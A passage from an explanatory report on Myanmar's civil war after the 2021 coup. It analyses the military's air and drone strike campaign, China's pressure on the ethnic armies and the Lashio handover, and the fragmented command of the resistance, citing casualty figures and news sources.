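| January to 21 October 2025 | 1,129 | aircraft, drone, paramotor and gyrocopter events | Myanmar Peace Monitor |
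| August 2025 to January 2026 | over 1,400 | strikes in open sources | UN, in The Nation |
| February 2021 to late October 2026 | 15,327 | single strikes, in 6,653 incidents | NUG, in The Straits Times |

Myanmar Peace Monitor counted about as many events in almost ten months of 2025 as ACLED counted in five, so the two must use different sources or rules. MoeMaKa's *The Coup Military Seeking Advantage Through Relentless Airstrikes* (2026) cites ISP-Myanmar's estimate of about 1,200 incidents a year since the war escalated in 2023, which is also well below ACLED's rate for 2025.

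The upward trend in strikes is clearer than the totals. ACLED's count for January to May rose almost sixfold between 2023 and 2025. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* reports that air and drone strikes in 2025, up to late November, were about 30 per cent above the 2024 level. The highest monthly count came in April 2025, just after an earthquake that killed more than 4,000 people and led to several ceasefire announcements. DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026), which uses the same data, finds that ground clashes levelled off after 2024 while air strikes kept rising.

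After Ye Win Oo took command in March 2026, groups of two to five jets regularly made repeated attacks on a single target. ACLED says this made the strikes deadlier for civilians and lowered its count of strike events, so the lower count for 2026 does not mean that the bombing eased.

The UN human rights office attributes at least 982 civilian deaths in 2025, including 287 children, to the military's air strikes (UN Geneva, 2026). That was 53 per cent more than in 2024, which implies about 640 deaths that year. Both figures are minimums. For August 2025 to January 2026, the UN verified 505 deaths from air attacks, but open sources put the number at 1,015 or more. The NUG, a party to the war, counts 6,467 civilian deaths from the coup to late October 2026, but that is about one death per incident, which is not obviously too high.

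About a third of the military's air and drone strikes in Mandalay, Sagaing and Magway targeted civilians, according to an analysis of ACLED data in Tearline, a publication of a US intelligence agency.

### Pazigyi

One of the deadliest air strikes of the war hit Pazigyi, a village in Kantbalu township, Sagaing, on 11 April 2023. People had gathered to open a local office of the resistance administration. A witness told AP that a jet dropped bombs directly on the crowd at about 8 a.m., and that a helicopter arrived about half an hour later and fired on the site.

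The first reports put the death toll at about 50, but it rose as people recovered and identified remains. Human Rights Watch later reported more than 160 deaths, including many children, and concluded that the jet had probably used an enhanced-blast bomb. These bombs produce a longer and more powerful blast than ordinary explosives of the same weight and are especially deadly in a crowd.

The regime's spokesman, Zaw Min Tun, confirmed the attack that evening. He said the target was a ceremony of the People's Defence Forces, and blamed some of the deaths on the resistance's own explosives. The first claim had some basis, since AP's witness said the dead included leaders of local armed groups. But the office was civilian and the crowd included many families. Survivors were already fleeing or helping the wounded when the helicopter attacked, so its attack is hard to explain as an attempt to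 hit those leaders.

### The strikes of late November 2026

Three strikes within three days killed nearly 80 people, according to the UN human rights chief. They came a week after the World Court's genocide ruling, and all three hit places outside the regime's control.

The first attack, on the afternoon of 26 November, hit a compound with a school and a monastery during a religious ceremony in In Yone, a village in Sinbaungwe township, Magway. The NUG and its local allies said the military used four 500-pound bombs, 12 artillery shells and seven suicide drones. *Myanmar opposition groups report more than 70 killed in military airstrikes* (Korea Times, 2026) cites the NUG's toll of about 20 civilians, including teachers and children, and nine resistance fighters.

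On 28 November a jet bombed Le Kyi Lone, a village near Moebye, where people were preparing for a displaced couple's wedding. News reports differ on whether the strike was in Kayah or Shan, because Moebye is on the Shan side of the border but Karenni forces are active there. The village had a school and displacement camps nearby. The Karenni resistance government said that 21 civilians died and 30 were wounded. Residents also reported 21 dead but more than 60 wounded, according to *Myanmar military strikes kill dozens in Rakhine and Kayah states, residents say* (2026). A witness in The Straits Times' *Airstrikes on wedding venue, other sites kill at least 30 in Myanmar* (2026) thought 17 people might have died.

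The same day, a jet attacked Mrauk-U, a town in Rakhine that the Arakan Army has held since February 2024. The Arakan Army said the jet dropped two 500-pound bombs at about 4 p.m. and two more at 7:50 p.m. A rescue official counted at least 24 dead and warned that some bodies were in pieces. An aid worker put the toll at about 28, and a local man quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Myanmar air strikes death toll rises to 50* put it at 29.

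The military rarely explains such attacks, but on 30 November it said the Magway strike had targeted a gathering of PDF fighters reported by a civilian informer and had harmed no civilians. The NUG's own figure of nine dead fighters makes the gathering plausible, though a local witness told Reuters that fighters only occasionally passed through the village and that there was no fighting at the time. The claim about civilians is much harder to believe. The day after the attack, Khin Yi Yi Zaw (2026) reported in *Myanmar junta airstrike kills at least 18, including schoolchildren, in Magway Region* that schoolchildren had been killed, citing both residents and resistance sources. Reuters could not independently verify either side's account.

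### From fighter jets to paragliders

The air force flies mostly Chinese and Russian jets, along with Russian Mi-35 attack and Mi-17 transport helicopters. It has also converted some transport planes to drop bombs, according to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026). The army also uses artillery where it still has a base within range. At In Yone, it used jets, guns and drones against one compound.

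In December 2024 the military began using paramotors, motorized paragliders that carry up to three people. Crews drop mortar rounds or other unguided explosives by hand from low altitude. The military uses gyrocopters, small two-seat aircraft with a free-spinning rotor, in the same way. Both are much cheaper than a helicopter and take less training to fly. They are slow enough to shoot down with a rifle, so the military tends to use them where resistance groups are short of guns and ammunition.

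Paramotors and gyrocopters have spread quickly in the dry zone, where many resistance groups are poorly armed. Fortify Rights, a human rights organisation, documented at least 304 attacks by these aircraft between December 2024 and mid-January 2026, according to Mizzima's *Fortify Rights report describes Myanmar junta’s increased use of paramotors and gyrocopters* (2026). In October 2025 a paramotor bombed a candlelit vigil held to mark a Buddhist festival and protest against the coming election. Progressive Voice's *Aerial Attacks Carried out by the Military Junta (September* (2026) counts 36 gyrocopter attacks in the last four months of 2025, which killed 11 civilians.

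The noise of a paramotor's engine normally gives people on the ground some warning. But the IIMM, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, is investigating several attacks in Sagaing in which pilots switched off their engines and glided towards the target. The military also combines cheap aircraft with expensive ones. Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta’s Airstrike Kills Seven Civilians in Sagaing’s Ye-U* reports that two gyrocopters and an Mi-35 helicopter attacked a vehicle repair shop in Ye-U township on 7 September 2026, killing seven people.

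### The drone contest

The resistance used cheap drones on a large scale before the army did. Its fighters converted crop-spraying drones, armed small camera drones, and later assembled their own aircraft from commercial parts. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 resistance drone strikes at over 600 locations. Arnold estimates that fighters dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones during Operation 1027. In Kayah State, resistance forces used drones to take the town of Shadaw without a firefight.

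They also attacked the air force on the ground. On 11 November 2024, they used 24 drones to attack the Shan Te air base and a neighbouring army base at Meiktila, in central Myanmar, damaging two Y-12 transport planes. The attackers spent almost a year planning the operation and lost a dozen drones in trials and the raid itself. According to Arnold, such attacks were never frequent enough to disrupt the use of fighter jets.

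The military had owned drones for years but used them mainly for surveillance. After Operation 1027 it copied its opponents. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China and refitted them for combat, and in July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare to train units to use them. Some of its improvised drones had the same design as those the resistance had long made. At Moebye in April 2025, it used a drone made of styrofoam and corrugated plastic, with wings like those of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone.

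The army also got better at stopping the resistance's drones. A jammer cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, so the drone crashes, flies home or hovers until its battery runs out. By 2025 almost all major bases had jammers that could block four frequency channels at up to 1,000 metres, while most resistance drones could use only three. One small group in Sagaing went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones. Jamming also endangers civilians. In November 2023 a jammed drone carrying a bomb crashed into a monastery in Muse, destroying it and injuring a novice monk.

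Lost drones also became harder to replace. The regime asked China to block exports of drones and parts to its opponents, and China tightened its controls in late 2024. An expert told ACLED that the price of an agricultural drone had risen from about $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 in 2025. These were evidently cheaper models than those the Three Brotherhood Alliance flew in 2023.

By mid-2025 Arnold judged that the military had taken the lead in drone warfare. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) recorded 15 drone strikes in two weeks of February 2026, 13 of them by the military. This is consistent with Arnold's judgment, but the period is very short. The resistance could still narrow the military's lead with drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Both sides in Ukraine use these drones, but Arnold found no similar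 shift in Myanmar during 2025.

### Bhamo and the limits of bombing

The siege of Bhamo, a river town in Kachin State, shows how firepower can help a garrison survive. The Kachin army and its allies attacked on 4 December 2024 and quickly took the airport and several other sites, but then their advance slowed. The defenders had drones with thermal and night-vision cameras, so they could find attackers in the dark and direct artillery or aircraft onto them. Mathieson reported that the garrison was holding out in early 2026, with supplies still arriving by river and air.

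Other garrisons fell despite the army's control of the skies, including those at Lashio and Ann in 2024. At Falam, in Chin State, jets bombed continually while the last troops held one base. The army left its jammers on, so the attackers gave up on drones and took the base with small arms. Air power seems to have worked best at Bhamo because it supported a garrison that still had artillery, supplies and enough men to defend its positions.

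Bombing also helped the army attack. In northern Shan State, drones inflicted heavy losses on the Ta'ang army around Nawnghkio before troops retook villages there. According to ACLED, the military also let lower-ranking officers order air strikes to weaken positions before units moved in. Troops still had to occupy those positions. ACLED reports that by July 2026 the army had retaken about 27 towns but had not fully restored its administration in them. Arnold concludes that drones cannot replace the soldiers the army needs to recapture and hold the territory it has lost.

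The army could use air strikes to disrupt local government where it had no troops to send. IISS found in 2025 that strikes far from the front often hit single buildings and probably targeted the opposition's administration and public services. In the first half of 2026, ACLED recorded at least six air strikes on detention centres run by resistance groups, which reportedly killed 153 people. These centres may hold captured soldiers, so the strikes may have killed some of the army's own men. In November, Richard Horsey of Crisis Group told Reuters that the regime wanted to force armed groups into talks on its terms and "punish the population in areas the regime does not control".

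This approach has not won back Mrauk-U, which the Arakan Army still held in November 2026, almost three years after taking it. An air strike on the town's hospital in December 2025 killed more than 30 people, and the attacks in November 2026 killed about as many.

### Fuel, parts and crews

The air force depends on foreign suppliers. In the first two years after the coup, Russia provided more than $400 million in arms and China an estimated $267 million, according to Arnold. Russia has supplied Su-30 fighters, Yak-130 light attack jets and surveillance drones, and its technicians live in Myanmar to maintain the aircraft. China provides most of the commercial drones, and Chinese specialists help Myanmar's arms factories. Without Russian parts and mechanics, the air force would probably have to fly its newer jets much less.

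Western governments tried to cut off the military's jet fuel. In March 2023 the United States imposed sanctions on companies that supplied it, and in August it threatened sanctions against anyone operating in Myanmar's jet fuel sector. ACLED recorded more than three times as many air strikes in the first five months of 2024 as in the same months of 2023. The UN human rights office still reported transfers of jet fuel in its review of August 2025 to January 2026, according to JURIST's *Myanmar’s humanitarian crisis deepens as foreign aid declines, UN report finds*.

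Sanctions may still have made fuel more expensive or harder to obtain, and nobody knows how many strikes there would have been without them. ACLED reported in 2025 that the regime was short of foreign currency for jet fuel. In August 2026, ACLED expected emigration and a shrinking economy to make costly operations harder to sustain.

The air force also needs crews who will keep flying. Some airmen left, including the captain Zay Thu Aung and the aircraft engineer Ko Thet. Published counts of defectors do not list airmen separately, but the rise in strikes after 2023 suggests the air force kept most of the crews it needed.

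Several things probably kept aircrews from defecting. They live on guarded bases, and many have spent years earning a rank and skills that would be of little use in a resistance camp. They rarely fight at close range, where exhaustion and fear drove many infantrymen to desert or surrender. They also do not face their victims as soldiers in a village do, though pilots can see the results of their strikes on video and must often know what they have hit. A pilot defecting with his jet would need a safe runway within range, and the resistance would then struggle to find fuel, parts and mechanics for it.

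Drones and paramotors make the military less dependent on jet crews. Most drones run on batteries, and neither drones nor paramotors need a fighter pilot. If some jet crews refused to fly, the military could keep bombing villages, though with smaller weapons and at shorter range. It would still need operators, mechanics and a secure launch site.

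## China's ceasefires and the return of Lashio

By 2025 the army had more men and better drones. It also had fewer enemies in the north, because China had pressed two of the strongest ethnic armies into truces. Northern Shan State depends heavily on China for fuel, food and medicine. China sent no troops, but from August 2024 it cut these supplies to make the Kokang army give back Lashio.

### What China wants

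China's most immediate interest is trade. According to ISP-Myanmar's *Sanctions with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), the ethnic armies had taken three of the five main trading posts on the border within a year of Operation 1027. Those three had handled 91 per cent of border trade by value since the coup. China also wants a route to the Indian Ocean. It operates a deep-sea port and an oil storage complex at Kyaukphyu in Rakhine State, and oil and gas pipelines run from there to Yunnan, the Chinese province bordering Myanmar.

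Kachin State supplies China with heavy rare earths, metals used in electric vehicles, wind turbines and advanced weapons. ISP-Myanmar's *The State of Myanmar* (2026) puts the value of these exports since 2017 at about $4.9 billion, 86 per cent of it after the coup. Meanwhile, scam centres in the borderlands were trafficking and defrauding large numbers of Chinese citizens.

Beijing also feared what might follow if the regime collapsed. It sees much of the resistance, particularly the NUG, as too close to the West, according to Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Dangerous Drift* (2025). This fear conflicted with its aim of closing the scam centres on the border, because the regime would not close them and the ethnic armies that offered to do so could also bring the regime down.

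### From distance to the Haigeng truce

China did not welcome the coup. Crisis Group's *Myanmar's New Administration* (2026) describes how China pushed the generals to come to terms with Aung San Suu Kyi. When they refused, China declined to recognise Min Aung Hlaing as head of state, and in December 2022 it let the UN Security Council pass its first resolution on Myanmar. Beijing thought Min Aung Hlaing incompetent and hostile to China, and his failure to act on the scam centres made matters worse.

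The extent of China's support for Operation 1027 is unclear. Crisis Group writes that Beijing "greenlighted" the offensive, while Reuters reported only that it looked the other way. In either case, China kept some control over the Kokang army. According to USIP, around the time the offensive began, China cut off electricity, internet and water to Kokang, services the group needed to develop the territory it was retaking.

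A week after Laukkai fell, the Three Brotherhood Alliance and the regime met in Kunming, the capital of Yunnan, for a third round of talks. The resulting truce took effect at 9 p.m. on 11 January 2024. According to the alliance's summary of the terms, recorded in the PA-X peace agreements database (*Haigeng Agreement*, 2024), the alliance promised not to attack army camps and hill posts in northern Shan State, and the regime promised not to shell or bomb territory the alliance held. Both sides promised not to harm Chinese citizens along the border or Chinese investments in Myanmar.

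The agreement let the alliance keep everything it had captured, and the summary mentions no monitors or penalties. The Kokang army could start governing and taxing Kokang. The regime kept Muse and Lashio, which USIP says the alliance had fully surrounded by then.

Further talks failed in May, and China seems to have blamed mainly the regime. On 1 June it restored Kokang's electricity, internet and water, perhaps hoping to persuade the Kokang army to stop fighting. But in doing so China gave up one of its best means of pressure, and the alliance resumed its offensive before the end of the month.

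### The blockade

The fall of Lashio in August 2024 turned China against the offensive. Beijing now thought the regime could disintegrate within months, according to Crisis Group. Foreign Minister Wang Yi flew to Naypyitaw that month, met Min Aung Hlaing for the first time since the coup and endorsed his plan for elections.

China then began closing the border. It shut a crossing into the Wa area next to Kokang on 24 August, according to The Nation's *China closes key border gates with Myanmar's Wa, MNDAA areas amid tensions*. By December, ISP-Myanmar counted 14 of 19 crossings closed and the other five restricted. ISP-Myanmar calls China's measures the "Five Cuts" because they cut off electricity, water, internet access, supplies and the movement of people.

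Civilians suffered most. Radio Free Asia's *China border restrictions prompts pricing surge in Myanmar* (2024) reported that October that the prices of rice, fuel and medicine had nearly doubled. Maung Saungkha, the BPLA's commander, told Reuters that even children's vaccines were not getting through.

A leaked record of a meeting in Yunnan on 27 August shows why China also put pressure on the Wa. *Leak reveals secret meeting between China’s envoy, Wa group on controlling MNDAA* (Asia News Network, 2024) cites sources close to the Wa who confirm that the meeting took place, though this does not verify everything in the record. According to the record, the blockade was largely failing because goods still reached Kokang through the Wa area and neighbouring Mongla. China's special envoy, Deng Xijun, told the Wa to stop selling arms to the Kokang army and the PDFs and to stop vehicles taking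 fuel, food or medicine into Kokang. He warned that if they refused, China would halt all trade with them and end its economic support.

The Kokang army gave way in stages. On 18 September it declared that it would not cooperate with the NUG or attack Mandalay or Taunggyi, the capital of Shan State, and asked China to mediate, but it stayed in Lashio. In November the regime announced that Yunnan had promised to keep the crossings to areas held by ethnic armies closed until both governments agreed to reopen them, Burma News International reported. Chinese authorities also detained the Kokang army's leader, Peng Daxun, allegedly to force a withdrawal. They said he was receiving medical treatment, according to Myanmar Now's *Kokang army to withdraw from Lashio under Chinese-brokered ceasefire with Myanmar junta*.

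### The handover of Lashio

The two sides agreed to a truce in Kunming in January 2025. China's foreign ministry did not mention Lashio when it announced the deal, but sources in both countries told Myanmar Now that the Kokang army had to leave the city by June. China reopened the crossing at Chinshwehaw almost immediately.

The Kokang army may have hoped to delay its departure. It was still setting up taxes in Lashio in the weeks before the handover, according to Crisis Group. But Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar insurgent army to withdraw from northern territory amid Chinese pressure* (2025) reports that it began clearing out its ward offices after another meeting with Chinese and regime representatives in early April.

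This time China sent monitors. Deng led a civilian team overland through contested territory to Lashio, where residents said he met both sides in a hotel. The Kokang army removed its staff and equipment on 18 April. In Radio Free Asia's *China monitors ceasefire as Myanmar rebel army hands northern city back* (2025), a resident described seeing at least 50 vehicles bring in soldiers in black masks early on 22 April. He identified them as members of Divisions 33, 77 and 99.

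The regime got back much less than it had lost. It received 12 urban districts, and the truce barred it from bombing areas held by the Kokang army, according to MoeMaKa's *Myanmar Military Reenters Lashio in Full Force* (2025). DVB reported that the Kokang army kept the city's outskirts and large areas outside historical Kokang that it had captured since 2023. Myanmar's state media ignored the ceasefire, and the regime reportedly warned senior officers not to criticise China.

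China's foreign ministry said both sides had invited the monitors, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Kokang army was hardly free to refuse, given the blockade and Peng's detention. The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar (2025), a group of experts critical of the regime, called the handover China's most direct intervention since the coup and said it contradicted China's professed policy of non-interference.

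### The Ta'ang truce and Mogok

The Ta'ang army held out nine months longer. In late August 2024, Chinese security officials sent it a letter threatening punitive measures unless it stopped fighting near the border. It refused and later captured the town of Hsipaw.

The army then drove the Ta'ang National Liberation Army back along the road from Mandalay to Lashio, retaking Nawnghkio in July 2025 and Kyaukme and Hsipaw in October. Its truce with the Kokang force probably helped, because it no longer had to fight both groups at once.

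On 28 October 2025, after two days of talks in Kunming, the Ta'ang army signed a truce that took effect the next day. It agreed to leave Mogok and nearby Momeik, also called Mongmit. The regime agreed to stop air strikes and offensives in Ta'ang areas and to advance no further, according to MoeMaKa's *Second Agreement Reached to Hand Back Territory Controlled by the Brotherhood Alliance* (2025). Myanmar Now's *TNLA to hand over Mongmit and Mogok to junta after China-brokered talks* noted that the Ta'ang announcement did not specify how long the truce would last.

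AFP dates the truce to late November, probably because the regime regained the two towns in the last week of that month. The October date comes from the Ta'ang army's statement, in Eleven Media's *Fighting halts in Ta’ang Areas following China-brokered ceasefire, says PSLF/TNLA*.

The deal was between the Ta'ang army and the regime, but it also forced the Mandalay PDF to leave Mogok. Mon Mon Nway Oo, a 24-year-old fighter who had helped capture the town, told AFP that she did not understand all the military reasons and knew only that they had to retreat.

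### Troops for other fronts, and less ammunition

The truces let the army move troops out of northern Shan State. Crisis Group says these reinforcements contributed to its gains in Kayah State, the dry zone and the south-east, but does not say how many battalions moved. In July 2024 the Mandalay PDF and its allies were about 20 kilometres from Mandalay city, but in March 2026 the army captured Tagaung, the last town the resistance held in Mandalay Region. Resistance groups still controlled many rural areas.

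The Wa gave in on weapons after about a year. On 20 August 2025 they told the Kokang and Ta'ang armies and a Shan group that they would no longer supply arms to anyone, according to CNI News' *UWSA meets with TNLA, SSPP, MNDAA* (2025). DMG (2025) reported that they also ended financial help. Petrol, food and building materials began crossing the border into the Wa area again in September and October, according to a source quoted in Eleven Media's *China eases Wa border restrictions after UWSA halts arms support*.

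The Ta'ang army signed its truce ten weeks after the Wa announcement, so losing the Wa as a supplier may have influenced its decision. The loss also raised black-market prices and made ammunition harder to find, which hurt PDFs far from the border that China could not easily have pressured directly.

### Support for the election

Beijing wanted the 2025–26 election to go ahead because it expected a nominally civilian government to be more predictable than open military rule. Xi Jinping met Min Aung Hlaing in Tianjin, China, in August 2025. After observing the first round of voting that December, Deng suggested that the election was part of a deal between the two leaders. Suu Kyi's party was excluded, and the army's party won 339 of the 420 contested seats.

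Xi was among the first foreign leaders to congratulate Min Aung Hlaing on becoming president. Xi gave him a state welcome in Beijing in June 2026, according to CNA's *China, Myanmar pursue deeper ties as leaders hold talks in Beijing* (2026). China's support also influenced other governments. Indian officials concluded that the regime was unlikely to fall soon and resumed high-level contacts, partly to avoid losing influence to China.

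### Did China save the regime?

Crisis Group calls China's decision to back the regime in August 2024 "pivotal", and the timing supports this view. The army had used up much of its mobile reserve by then, and the first conscripts had begun training only that spring. Some resistance groups wanted to march on Mandalay, but within weeks of China's decision the Kokang army had ruled out joining them. China therefore gave the regime time to train and deploy its conscripts.

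Beijing feared a collapse, but USIP thought one unlikely in the near term, even after Lashio fell. ISP-Myanmar considers it misleading to credit the regime's survival to China alone, and points to conscription, more effective air power and the delegation of decisions to lower-ranking officers. Anthony Davis writes in Asia Times that the army had also learned to coordinate infantry, artillery, drones and aircraft, with help from Russian advisers. The army retook Nawnghkio, Kyaukme and Hsipaw by force before the Ta'ang truce.

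Comparing the fronts suggests that the truces mattered. The army had conscripts and drones everywhere, yet it made much less progress against the Arakan Army and the Kachin, who had not accepted Chinese truces. But these were also two of its strongest opponents, and Davis estimates that the Arakan Army alone has 40,000 regular troops. The army also advanced in Kayah State without a truce there, though with troops freed from the north. China probably did not save the regime on its own, but without its pressure the army would have had to rebuild while fighting a larger coalition.

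Another view is that China was hedging between the two sides, which is true in the sense that it wanted the regime to survive but not to destroy the armies on the border. It restored Kokang's electricity weeks before the second offensive and later let the Kokang army keep most of its conquests. ISP-Myanmar argues that China needs good relations with the border armies to put pressure on the regime and protect Chinese investments. But after August 2024 China strongly favored the regime, giving it fighter jets and diplomatic backing while blockading the ethnic armies.

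### Where the pressure failed

In late 2024 China summoned Kachin leaders and told them to stop their offensive. A day after the meeting, the Kachin army captured Pangwa, a border town in the main rare-earth mining area. China closed its crossings to Kachin territory, and in November the Kachin army closed the crossings on its own side, stopping rare-earth exports, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar’s Kachin rebels stop rare earth exports to China* (2024).

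China could not blockade the Kachin for long without hurting its own industry. Crisis Group sees this as one reason Beijing pressed them less hard than the Kokang and Ta'ang armies. But a long stoppage would also hurt the Kachin army, because it relies on income from the mines and most of their output goes to China.

The Arakan Army is even harder for China to coerce. Rakhine State does not border China, so China has no crossings to close. The Arakan Army controls nearly all of the state and threatens Kyaukphyu, so China needs its cooperation to protect the port and pipelines. The regime has reportedly asked China to help arrange a ceasefire, but Crisis Group doubts that Beijing can force the Arakan Army to accept one.

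Deng has told the regime's peace committee that China is ready to keep hosting its talks with ethnic armies, according to a Burmese-language report by DVB. But in June 2026 the Kachin and the Arakan Army were both still fighting.

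## Divided command in the resistance

China could make separate deals with the Kokang and Ta'ang armies because they, like many other forces fighting the regime, did not take orders from the NUG. The regime's army had one commander-in-chief, who could move battalions from Shan State to the dry zone. The NUG had a defence ministry, some 300 battalions and several joint committees, but it could command only part of the resistance, and even its own battalions sometimes refused to move.

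### Who could give orders to whom

In October 2021 the NUG and allied ethnic armies set up the Central Command and Coordination Committee, or C3C, to direct the PDFs, according to The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar Civilian Government Forms Military Command Structure* (2021). Naing Htoo Aung, secretary of the NUG's defence ministry, told Myanmar Now that the committee would put the war under one chain of command. But he said it would have "a collective leadership", and he would not say which ethnic armies belonged to it. The plan was for five regional commands, plus some battalions directly under the ministry. The Karen National Union had a separate arrangement with the NUG, which became known as Joint Command and Coordination, or J2C.

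By December 2022 the resistance had northern, central and southern commands. According to Mizzima, the NUG's defence minister, Yee Mon, told PDF soldiers that senior ethnic army leaders already headed all three and that the soldiers must follow that chain of command. A Bamar recruit could therefore belong to an NUG battalion and fight under a Kachin or Karen general.

The ministry also built its own hierarchy. When its senior commanders met in August 2025, it had a commander-in-chief, a central command, numbered military regions and ten regional commands, according to MoeMaKa. It had the formal structure of a national army, but it could not arm all of its battalions and township defence teams, as Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Transitional National Unity Government (T-NUG)* notes. A battalion that bought its own rifles with local donations had little to lose by ignoring the ministry.

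Many groups were outside this structure. In early 2024 DVB reported that about 400 local defence forces were acting on their own. The NUG's spokesman, Kyaw Zaw, told DVB that the PDFs now had a systematic chain of command, but added, "I wouldn't say it's perfect." Hein Htoo Zan (2023) reported in *Pro-Democracy Groups in Myanmar’s Sagaing Agree to Set Up Consultative Council* that Sagaing alone had more than 200 resistance groups, 173 of which attended a conference in May 2023 to plan a common council for the region.

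Neighbouring units could also have different superiors. Around Demoso and Loikaw, some battalions answered directly to the NUG's ministry and others were local defence forces, according to HDFF's profile of the Karenni resistance.

### Mogok: who decided, who supplied, who kept the town

The Mandalay PDF was formally under the NUG's ministry. In practice, according to ISP-Myanmar, it ran some of its own operations because it was far from the NUG's regional commands. The NUG had some say in the campaign that took Mogok, since its leaders had helped plan the second phase of Operation 1027. But it is unclear whether the Mandalay PDF or the Ta'ang army chose the town as a target.

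The Mandalay PDF relied heavily on its northern allies for ammunition, and the Ta'ang army decided what happened to Mogok. When the Ta'ang army agreed to give the town back, neither the Mandalay PDF nor the NUG was a party to the truce.

PDFs had more control over towns they had captured themselves, but could not always defend them. PDF-led forces took Kawlin in Sagaing in November 2023, but the army had retaken most of it by 11 February 2024.

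The NUG was an unreliable supplier even to some of its own fighters. One told CNI News that the NUG had made no preparations for his unit and contacted them only when the unit had to retreat, with 210 bullets left. This is one man's complaint, but it fits the ministry's general shortage of weapons.

### Why there was no single commander

The ethnic armies had little reason to obey the NUG, which was newer and weaker. They had experienced officers, bases and their own income, all of which the NUG needed. Naing Htoo Aung told Than Lwin Times that the ethnic armies' leadership, experience and resources had made better strategy possible. Some brigades within the ethnic armies also made their own decisions. In September 2022 a Rakhine politician, Pe Than, noted that one Karen brigade had issued its own rules for PDFs, and he urged the NUG to take central command of all PDFs, according to CNI News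 (2022).

Fighters, including those in the NUG's own forces, were also reluctant to leave their home areas. MoeMaKa's *Reorganization and Consolidation Needed Amid Shifts in NUG/MOD-aligned Battalions* (2025) describes three battalions in southern Shan State that left the ministry in early 2025, reportedly because they had refused orders to relocate. The White Tiger and Galone columns in southern Karen State left at about the same time. They reportedly could not or would not follow relocation orders from a joint command of the ministry and the Karen National Union. Those who had taken up arms to defend their villages may have seen little sense in leaving, particularly if the NUG could not supply them elsewhere.

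Political distrust made a common command harder to build. By early 2026, according to ISP-Myanmar, major groups had walked out of the National Unity Consultative Council, which was meant to bring the NUG, ethnic armies and activists together. Some groups were discussing a council of ethnic organisations without the NUG, while the NUG wanted a "Federal Supreme Council". ISP-Myanmar also questions the attempt by the NUG and the Karen, Karenni and Chin organisations to unite as the future units of a federation, not simply as allies in a war. This approach probably slowed them down, because they had to argue about the shape of the future state while still losing territory.

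Geography also divided the resistance, because its armies depend on different neighbours for access and supplies. The Karen and Karenni rely on Thailand, the Chin on India, and the northern armies on China. Beijing could therefore force the Ta'ang army to negotiate but had no similar hold over the Karen. A common headquarters would have had to ask some members to risk their border trade for a campaign hundreds of kilometres away.

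### What the divisions cost

The army could fight its opponents one at a time. ISP-Myanmar finds that even the Three Brotherhood armies, which had attacked together effectively, differed in how well they could coordinate their defence and in how exposed they were to counter-offensives. The regime also used peace talks to keep its opponents apart. On 31 July 2026 Min Aung Hlaing announced that 13 ethnic armed organisations had joined his talks, but ACLED reports that none of them was fighting the army at the time. The Kachin army still insisted that any serious talks must include groups aligned with the NUG.

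Some resistance groups fought each other for money. ACLED reports deadly infighting over a crude oil site at Myaing, in Magway, while the army was advancing on the same township. Oil could pay for weapons that the NUG did not supply, and no commander had authority over all the groups that wanted the oil. Groups also became rivals over who could collect taxes and tolls.

Weak command also made abuses difficult to punish. The NUG accused members of the Burma National Revolutionary Army, a group in Sagaing led by Bo Nagar, of murder, assault and the sexual abuse of minors. The NUG's spokesman told DVB that PDF members were trying to arrest them, but Bo Nagar surrendered to the regime first. The NUG had few civilian police to send instead. Myanmar Peace Monitor lists NUG administrators in 173 townships, but security teams in only 41 and police forces in eight, so in many places the strongest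 armed group probably had to police itself.

Division may also make it harder to negotiate an end to the war. ISP-Myanmar argues that the many armed groups, with no single chain of command, cannot agree that fighting on is pointless. Any leader who proposes talks also risks being called a traitor by the others.

### The case for loose command

A resistance without a single headquarters is harder to destroy. In 2021 local groups could recruit their neighbours and start fighting before the NUG had much of an army, and a village militia could ambush a convoy without waiting for approval.

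*Myanmar Is Not ‘in Transition’*, a pro-resistance opinion piece from The Diplomat that the Lemkin Institute republished, goes further and argues that foreign analysts mistake diversity for weakness. It credits hundreds of small PDFs in Sagaing and Magway with wearing down the army's manpower and supplies, and says Operation 1027 would have been unthinkable without them. The article offers little evidence for this, but the army did have to keep troops in the dry zone, and its northern garrisons were badly undermanned when the offensive began. The article also says ethnic armies trained and commanded many of these PDFs, so they were not purely local initiatives.

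The army tested the value of dispersal in November 2026. Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases* cites a state newspaper's claim that troops took 11 positions on the border between Mon State and Bago Region in six days. They included the NUG's special region command headquarters, about 120 kilometres north-east of Yangon, and a Karen battalion headquarters. Reporters could not verify the claim, but nobody had challenged it, and neither the NUG nor the Karen National Union immediately responded. Air strikes in late September had hit the command headquarters' communications outpost and killed five of its members, including a soldier who had defected.

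The special region command had said it controlled 12 PDF battalions, about 4 per cent of the 300 or so the NUG claims. Even its complete collapse would have left most of the NUG's forces in place. The state newspaper reported four clashes and the capture of weapons, drones and computers, but these don't show how many fighters the command lost. Losing the computers could do more lasting damage if they held names or plans.

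Small independent groups are better suited to ambushes and sabotage than to defending towns against artillery and aircraft. ACLED found in August 2026 that losses were pushing the resistance from large coordinated offensives back towards defensive guerrilla warfare. Loose command may help the resistance survive that kind of war, but makes another campaign on the scale of Operation 1027 much harder to organise.

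### The Steering Council

On 30 March 2026, the day Min Aung Hlaing handed over command of the army, his opponents founded the Steering Council for the Emergence of a Federal Democratic Union (SCEF). Its six founders were the NUG, the committee of ousted legislators, and the Karen, Kachin, Karenni and Chin organisations that had backed the new forces since the coup. The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar's *The International Community Must Back Myanmar’s Historic Revolutionary Steering Council* (2026), a statement of support, calls the SCEF the most significant formal alliance of its kind since the coup. The Arakan Army and the Mon armed groups stayed out, according to Karen News' *KNU calls for collective effort to build a federal union* (2026).

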